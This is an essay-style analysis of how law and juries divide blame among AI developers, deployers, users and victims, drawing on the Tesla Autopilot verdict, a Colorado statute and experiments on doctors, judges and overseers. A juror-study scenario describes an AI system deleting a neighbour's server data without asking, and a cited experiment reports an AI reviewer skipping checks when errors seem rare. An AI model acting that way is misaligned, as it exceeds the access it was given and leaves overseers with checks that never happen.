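Joint and several liability protects the guest, who was the least at fault of the three in this example, from the risk that the owner has no money. It can look unfair to the company, which pays three times its share. A company with only 1% of the fault could have to pay nearly the whole loss. The European Union has chosen to protect the injured person in its new Product Liability Directive, which lets someone with a claim against two companies for the same damage hold them jointly and severally liable.

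Several liability divides fault rather like a Shapley division, with shares that add up to the whole. Joint and several liability is closer to Chockler and Halpern's scores, since each party whose mistake was necessary scores 1 and can owe the full amount. But if two people throw rocks at the same moment and either rock would have broken a bottle, each scores only 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that American courts may still make either of them pay for the whole bottle, because another person's wrong does not reduce a defendant's own responsibility.

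### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a recent case, a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, which made the system that was helping him drive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

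In August 2025 a jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally uses several liability, so the $42 million covers only Tesla's third of the total loss, which must have been nearly $130 million.

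Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver partly worked, although the article suggests it may not work with juries. The jury assigned McGee two thirds of the fault, which reduced what Tesla owed by more than $80 million. This split is consistent with Awad and colleagues' experiments, in which people blamed the human more when a human and a machine both made a mistake. But one verdict can't confirm that pattern, and McGee was easy to blame because he was looking for his phone while driving.

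Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

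Business groups have attacked both parts of the award. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies say the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees that Tesla had no such duty, there may be no fault left to divide, and the families could lose the whole award. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues more narrowly that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

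That part of the argument is weak, because a share measures how one party's fault compares with another's. A company that behaved outrageously could still be assigned only 33% of the fault if the driver behaved worse. Whether Tesla deserved punishment depends on what Tesla did, not on what McGee did with his phone. A better objection is that the punishment was too large. The $200 million is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about one and a half times the whole loss, so this objection depends partly on which of the two amounts is used for comparison.

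Florida could change the law whatever the judges decide. Electrek reports that state records show a lobbying firm has begun working for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, includes a rule about shares of blame for automated decisions. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public services, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, wrote in May that a legal challenge by xAI might delay it.

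When somebody brings a discrimination claim that Colorado law already allows, the law requires the court to decide how much of the fault belongs to developers and how much to deployers. It does not create a new right to sue. If an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants and the agent ranks women lower for no good reason, a court might find the employer 70% at fault for ignoring complaints and the developer 30% at fault for doing too little testing. The law creates no new joint and several liability, so unless an existing rule provides otherwise, a rejected applicant may be unable to collect the developer's 30% from the employer if the developer has gone bankrupt.

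The law also stops the two companies from undoing the division by contract. If the developer promises to cover all discrimination claims against the employer, that promise is void to the extent that it covers the employer's own wrongdoing. The ban does not apply if the developer gave the required information about its product and the customer then used it for an unintended purpose. Companies may still buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats the ban on such contracts as one of the main changes from the state's earlier AI law.

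A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. This may tempt developers to describe their products narrowly. But a developer can't easily escape liability with a warning in the manual if its salespeople promise something else, because advertising a use is enough to meet this condition.

Under the rule, the court divides fault only between developers and deployers. A company does not count as a developer if its model ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. The manager who accepted the agent's ranking gets no share either, which protects the person most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone but makes her employer answer for her carelessness. The rule covers only discrimination, so it would not have helped the hotel guest.

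### What jurors do with the agent's share

The law gives an agent no share of the fault, but many jurors would like to give it one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 199 American graduates acted as jurors online. Each judged two of four stories about a loss of $100,000. In one story, a restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbour, who sells electronics. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. It finds that the server is full and deletes most of the neighbour's orders without asking. The neighbour had set up the server himself and ignored two emails recommending backups.

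The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Jurors did so in 37% of answers about the deleted orders, but in only 10% of answers about a man who ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor before starting a diet. Unlike Joo, the experiment found almost no link between blaming an AI and seeing a mind in it, with correlations of about 0.1. This may be because the jurors rated the AI systems they use every day rather than the one in the story.

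The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three parties. In 97 answers, jurors had given the AI a share, which they now had to reassign. One juror judged a story about a novelist whose unpublished book leaks after an editor uploads it to an AI system. The table compares the juror's two answers with two possible ways of redistributing the AI's 15%.

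| | Victim | User | Deployer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |
| If the deployer took the AI's whole share | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| If every share grew in proportion | 11.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | – |

The first calculation assumes that the deployer should answer for its AI. The deployer's share should then have risen from 40% to 55%, and the others should have stayed the same. Instead, the victim's share rose by 15 points and the user's by 10, leaving the deployer 25 points below the expected 55%. By this measure, jurors moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%).

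The second calculation assumes only that the juror should have kept the shares of the deployer, user and victim in proportion to one another. Together they had 85% of the fault, so each original share is divided by 0.85, which raises the deployer's from 40% to 47.1%. This juror still gave the victim 13 points more than the victim's rescaled share, and the user 4 points more than the user's. By this stricter measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave the victim or the user extra fault. The calculation leaves out two answers that gave the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to rescale.

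Such changes can cost the victim a lot. If this juror had decided the case under comparative negligence and several liability, the novelist would have recovered $75,000. If the deployer had taken the AI's whole share, the novelist would have recovered $90,000 and the deployer would have paid $55,000 instead of $30,000.

The 73% figure is more striking, but it depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. Another juror, whose answer counts towards the 73%, started with the same four numbers and changed them to 12%, 41% and 47%, which only scales up the remaining shares. In two of the four stories, the experimenters had written the facts so that the company's product did not cause the harm, so giving the company the AI's share would be odd. The 27% is better evidence that users and victims take on blame meant for a machine. Even so, some jurors would probably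 have changed their answers on a second look, and no group answered twice with the AI still on the list to show how many.

The jurors were also much better at ranking the parties than at giving them percentages. The experimenters sorted the parties by each juror's answers to the Path Model's questions, such as whether a party could and should have prevented the harm. When a juror's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When the answers counted equally against two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% under random shuffling. A jury's finding that the user was more at fault than the deployer may therefore deserve more trust than its finding that the split was 60 to 30, but the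 split determines how much each party pays.

This is especially awkward where a single percentage point can decide the whole claim. In the last part of the experiment, some jurors learned about a rule with a threshold, such as one that awards nothing to a victim with 50% of the fault, and a calculator showed them the dollar award their percentages would produce. They crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only about rules without one. Together, the threshold rules made an outcome that favoured the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, but the true effect could be close to zero. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his claim, and gave the same reasons as before. An earlier study by Best and Donohue, which the paper cites, found that real juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%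 in states where that would defeat the claim, but those states may differ from the rest in other ways.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* recommends joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. If a jury moved the AI's share to a user with no money, the victim could collect it from the deployer, as long as the jury had found the deployer at least slightly at fault. The change would not help if the share moved only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, because the court would deduct it from the damages.

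A more direct remedy would be to add the AI's share to the deployer's, as courts already do with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, so the employer could owe the full damages. To do the same for AI agents, the law would have to treat them like employees and let juries assign them a share of the fault.

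## Whether following or overriding the agent's advice protects a professional

When a doctor uses an AI system and a patient is harmed, the doctor's share of the fault depends partly on whether she followed or overrode the system's advice, which may have been right or wrong.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Usually no harm | Harm that the advice would have prevented |
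| Advice is wrong | Harm that she could have prevented | Usually no harm |

Lawsuits against a doctor normally arise when she followed bad advice or overrode good advice. People may not forgive these two mistakes equally. Someone who thinks a doctor is there to catch the machine's errors will blame her more for following bad advice, while someone who sees the advice as a warning will blame her more for ignoring good advice. If people reliably forgive one mistake more easily, a doctor who is unsure about the advice can protect herself by risking that mistake.

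### Accepting or rejecting a dose

Malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care, so some legal scholars expected it to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Either decision harms the patient, so a doctor who accepts has followed wrong advice and one who rejects has overridden right advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

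In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

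| Dose the doctor gave | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | Germans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice therefore got a better rating than one who gave the standard dose against its advice, which was the opposite of what the legal scholars had expected.

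Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern returned, but the AI's agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The question's wording differed between the two experiments, so attitudes may have changed less than this suggests. All three of the newer groups gave similar ratings to accepting and rejecting the larger dose, but rated accepting the standard dose clearly higher than rejecting it. The German doctors were more lenient than the public and thought it equally reasonable to accept either dose.

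### The scan that the AI flagged

Ratings of reasonableness are not verdicts. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked for verdicts in an experiment that the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two cases against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. In one case she missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain scan:

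| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Overriding good advice hurt the radiologist's defence much more than following bad advice helped it. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient was almost 20 percentage points higher than when the story had no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was only about six points lower, which could easily be chance because the participants were split among five versions.

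The jurors had some reason to blame the radiologist, because the AI's flag was a specific warning, like the smell of chlorine at the hotel pool. But the strength of the warning depends on how many false alarms the system raises. Suppose it checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 19 of those 20 along with 49 (5%) of the 980 healthy scans. Then 49 of its 68 flags are false alarms, and a good radiologist will override most of them, but a jury sees only the flag she should not have overridden. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and his participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist once they knew the system's error rates.

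In March 2026 the same team published a follow-up in Nature Health that used the brain scan again. The AI flagged the bleed, but the radiologist saw none. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. When she had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is close to the share in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, so the extra reading removed most of the added liability risk from disagreeing with the AI, though it did not help the patient.

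It isn't clear why, because the radiologist in the second story both worked harder and formed her own opinion before she saw the AI's. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, allows for either explanation. The experiment also did not test whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

None of these participants heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. The systems in the stories also gave a single recommendation, whereas an agent might order a scan, read it and book the treatment.

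### Knowing when the AI is wrong

To avoid both following bad advice and overriding good advice, a doctor must know when to trust the system. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue in JAMA Health Forum that this burden is "almost superhuman." A doctor who could always tell when the AI was wrong would have little need for it. The people who judge her decision afterwards already know how the case ended, which makes the right choice look easier than it was.

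Refusing to use AI may not protect a professional from blame. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented her error. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* accepts this possibility but says that courts must consider how hard it is to introduce such a tool. Britain's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying one and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

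The law requires a doctor to make a reasonable decision, not necessarily the right one, so "superhuman" overstates the standard. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments seem to have understood this, because all but one of the averages in the table are above the midpoint of the scale, even though every decision harmed the patient. But the brain scan verdicts suggest that jurors can be much harsher when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong.

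*Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, quotes Myers's co-author at the University of Texas as saying that hospital administrators should take on more of the burden by collecting doctors' feedback and tracking when the AI's advice was useful. These records would also help doctors in court. For example, a radiologist who knew that seven in ten of the AI's flags at her hospital were false alarms could give a jury a reason for overriding one.

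### How expected blame changes the decision

Following advice protects a doctor only after something has gone wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that her overall risk also depends on how likely each choice is to cause harm. Take a doctor choosing between two doses who thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI has recommended the wrong one. Suppose, borrowing roughly from the brain scan verdicts, that she would lose 50% of lawsuits over bad advice she followed and 75% of lawsuits over good advice she overrode. If every harmed patient sues, her chance of losing a lawsuit is

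0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% if she follows the advice

0.45 × 0.75 = 33.75% if she overrides it

The safer choice for the clinician is the one she thinks is more likely to harm the patient. Overriding the AI becomes safer for her only when she is more than 60% sure it is wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who cares about the outcome but faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake made against a recommendation. The penalty may come from a lawsuit or an audit, or it may be psychological, because people mind a loss more when they compare it with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation.

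In their model, the decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a doctor, the safe action might be to order a biopsy and the risky one to send the patient home. Let U be the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, M the harm of a missed cancer, and D the extra cost to the doctor of missing a cancer after the AI recommended a biopsy. She sends the patient home only if she thinks the probability of cancer is no higher than

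U / (U + M + D)

Suppose U is 1, M is 9 and D is 10. The AI recommends a biopsy. After considering this advice and examining the patient herself, the doctor puts the probability of cancer at 6%.

| | Expected harm to the patient | Expected cost as the doctor feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Order the biopsy | 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Send the patient home | 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 | 0.06 × (9 + 10) = 1.14 |

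The doctor believes the biopsy is probably unnecessary and the patient would be better off without it, but she orders it anyway. Because of the extra cost, she sends patients home only if their risk is 5% or less, instead of 10% or less, so every patient between 5% and 10% gets a biopsy that she thinks is a mistake.

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, expects radiologists to react in much this way. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for them, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. A needless test is the less risky error for the doctor because, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, an insurer may complain about it but it is unlikely to lead to a malpractice suit.

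McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the extra penalty for mistakes made by going against a recommendation makes people follow recommendations more often and never improves the results. In some situations, people would decide better with no recommendation, because the fear of contradicting it stops them from using what they know. The effect is largest in uncertain cases, since a doctor who is sure of the answer doesn't worry about being wrong.

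One remedy is to let the system answer "don't know" in borderline cases. The doctor then has no advice to contradict and can go back to her 10% limit. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a well-designed system with this third answer can do at least as well as either the doctor or the system alone. This assumes that nobody blames her more for a mistake after a "don't know".

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

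This extra burden is an assumption of the model. The best field evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied a change in how Kentucky's judges set bail, using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer used a checklist to score the risk that the defendant would commit another crime or miss a court date. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low, moderate or high and who set bail within minutes.

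In June 2011 a new state law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". The checklist stayed the same and judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations matter only because of the information they contain.

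In fact, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. But the law had also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright dealt with this in several steps:

1. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk. After the law, defendants just below this line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
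2. Some of this gap came from the labels themselves and from differences in criminal records. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the gap was 6.5 points.
3. The difference between the two gaps, 6.2 points, is the effect of the recommendation if judges had always used the risk levels.
4. Albright estimates that they had used them in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

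Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more common in these borderline cases. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything from hearing that these defendants were low risk, but the share released without money bail still rose from 66% to about 81%.

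Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person she kept in jail would have behaved. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law some of the blame for releasing a defendant could go to the legislature. The doctor in the biopsy example became too cautious because she feared contradicting the AI, whereas the recommendation in Kentucky made cautious judges more willing to take a risk.

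The study did not measure whether judges were afraid of blame. They may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a recommendation than to give a reason against it. Albright writes in the current abstract only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that could cover these explanations.

Elections provide more direct evidence about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. An approaching election makes a judge's mistakes more damaging to her but gives her no new information about the defendant. The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants committed crimes or missed court.

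A professional who follows an AI agent's advice may be less protected from blame than Kentucky's judges were when they followed a checklist's recommendation. An elected legislature had decided what those judges should do with the checklist's score. A doctor who follows an agent can cite only the company that made it and the hospital that adopted it, and neither has a legislature's authority to tell her what to do.

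### When deference is the better choice

If the system is more accurate than the professional, pressure to follow it could be good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

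This suggests comparing the professional with the system only in the cases where she overrides it, rather than across all her work. Suppose a system chooses between two treatments for each of 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. Two doctors each override it 30 times. The first is right 20 times, so she corrects 20 errors and adds 10, which leaves 40. The second is right only 10 times, so she corrects 10 and adds 20, which leaves 60. Pressure to defer would help the second doctor's patients but hurt the first's, even though the first doctor might be less accurate than the system if she worked alone.

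Blame is a poor way to apply that pressure, because a jury that hears about one failed override cannot tell which kind of doctor made it. A hospital that keeps records of overrides can tell the two kinds apart, so it could ask only the second doctor to get a colleague's opinion before she contradicts the system.

Some people would go further and remove the doctor. In a JAMA opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI will probably be ready to do some medical work alone by 2030. According to Medical Economics, they say that when AI is consistently better than humans, it also does better without their help. Two of the co-authors, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, have a commercial interest in the question. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the American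 Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want AI to remain in a supporting role.

If Emanuel and his co-authors are right about a particular task, a doctor who supervises the AI can help patients only if she rarely overrides it. But a patient could still sue her when the AI is wrong, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

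## Whether the threat of blame makes people check more carefully

Even if it is unfair to blame a doctor for an AI system's mistakes, the threat of blame might make her look harder for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, and students could catch these errors by checking other instruments. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Making students answer for other things, such as their speed, did not have this effect.

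A manager who counts how many of an agent's outputs an employee approves each hour is holding the employee accountable for speed, even if the employee's contract makes her responsible for mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time push people to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them.

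### Students and pilots

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a related experiment that shows how strong the bias can be. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced all but six of the events. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew the gauges were always right.

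These students knew the aid missed some events, and guessed that it announced about 81% of them, when it actually announced 94%. Evidently, people can know that a machine makes mistakes without watching for them. But the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (89 against 84), so an aid can improve someone's work and also cause the particular mistakes she is blamed for.

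Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. A pilot's licence and life already depend on noticing errors, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

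A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a more encouraging result. In it, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but holding students accountable removed the difference. The worse aid was wrong 40% of the time, so motivated students had many errors to find, whereas a good AI agent rarely makes that many.

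### Warnings, bonuses and feedback

More recent experiments with AI systems suggest that accountability has less effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Beforehand, some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and others read only general information. The warning about errors made people check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* support the finding that warnings help, since people who received a warning picked up less of an AI's bias.

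A line in the instructions about responsibility is a weak threat, because nothing happens to participants who ignore it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, put money at stake. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI chat that got some of the puzzles wrong. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. When people in this group consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group.

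That is a large improvement, but people still followed the wrong answer more often than not. Even with a good reason to be careful, the paid group solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64% of those they did without the AI. Time pressure also reduced accuracy. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, regular users of the AI solved 20% of the puzzles it got wrong when they had unlimited time, and 12% when they had 30 seconds.

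Shaw and Nave did not test the money and the feedback separately. Money alone may do little. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered people checking facts a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, and the bonus did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI help. That task was different from Shaw and Nave's, and an all-or-nothing bonus may not motivate someone who expects to fall short of 80%. But if feedback caused most of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study, blame is a poor substitute, because it arrives months or years after the decision and only when somebody notices the error.

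No participant in these experiments faced a threat of serious blame. The registered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) comes closer, because it tests how accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors affects people's reliance on the tool. It is due to run until December 2027.

### Why rare errors get through

Suppose an agent drafts a bank's decisions on loan applications and gets one in 200 wrong. An employee spends five minutes reviewing each draft and catches 60% of the errors. The cost of each error she catches is

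1 / (0.005 × 0.6) ≈ 333 reviews

333 × 5 minutes ≈ 28 hours

She therefore catches one error about every three and a half days. On six days out of ten, the drafts she reads contain no errors. If she approved every draft unread, she would be right 99.5% of the time. Even when she does her job properly, she misses one wrong decision in every 500 drafts.

In theory, a modest threat should be enough to keep her careful. Her review lowers the chance that a wrong decision goes out from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. If she values her time at £20 an hour, the review costs her £1.67, so it is worth doing if each wrong decision that goes out costs her at least about £556 (£1.67 ÷ 0.003). Losing her job would cost far more. But this calculation assumes that she can choose to pay attention just as she can choose to stay at her desk. Someone who intends to read every draft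 may still stop taking in the words after two days without finding a mistake.

Each error takes longer to catch when the agent is more accurate. If only one draft in 400 is wrong, the employee spends 56 hours checking for each error she catches, even if she stays just as alert, and she probably won't. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that people checking facts made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. That saves time when the confidence is justified, but the AI's most confident mistakes then get the least scrutiny. Participants generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so gullibility alone doesn't explain their reduced effort.

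Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. No patient's health was at stake, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be in a clinic.

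Besides boredom, a low error rate can lead a reviewer to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer of another model's drafts. The reviewer could look up any of nine lines in a company's financial statement, and the experimenters told it how often the drafts contained errors. In 96% of its reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from nothing to all nine somewhere between a 2% and a 5% error rate. The result is not direct evidence about people, but a bank that replaced its employee with this reviewer could expect it to check almost none of the loan decisions, because their error rate is 0.5%.

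### Overseers with one button

People may also check less if they stop feeling that the outcome depends on them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos of the drone running into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The correct action was always available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash.

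Afterwards, people who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than people who could select from two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. As long as people had at least two actions, the number made no difference to how responsible they felt.

The group with one action also chose correctly most often, which is unsurprising because the only button that worked in the first nine videos was the right one. Their accuracy therefore reflects the simulated AI more than the people overseeing it.

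It is less clear whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract says that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but its results section reports a statistically significant difference (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), found between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. The paper does not explain the contradiction, so its claim that losing their choice did not change how people saw the AI is doubtful.

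Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their experiment, accuracy improved only when no choice was left. They also warn against giving overseers a choice in name only. All participants could reject every action, for example, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

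The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they checked. If overseers behave like the pilots, one who no longer feels accountable may also check less. Her employer can still write in her contract that she answers for every crash, but she would then be exposed to blame without feeling the responsibility that was supposed to make her careful.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but a television programme was streaming on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

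In its 2019 report, the NTSB also strongly criticized Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether they were following its rules. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

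Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The following year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Many people see Vasquez as a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish took the name from the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

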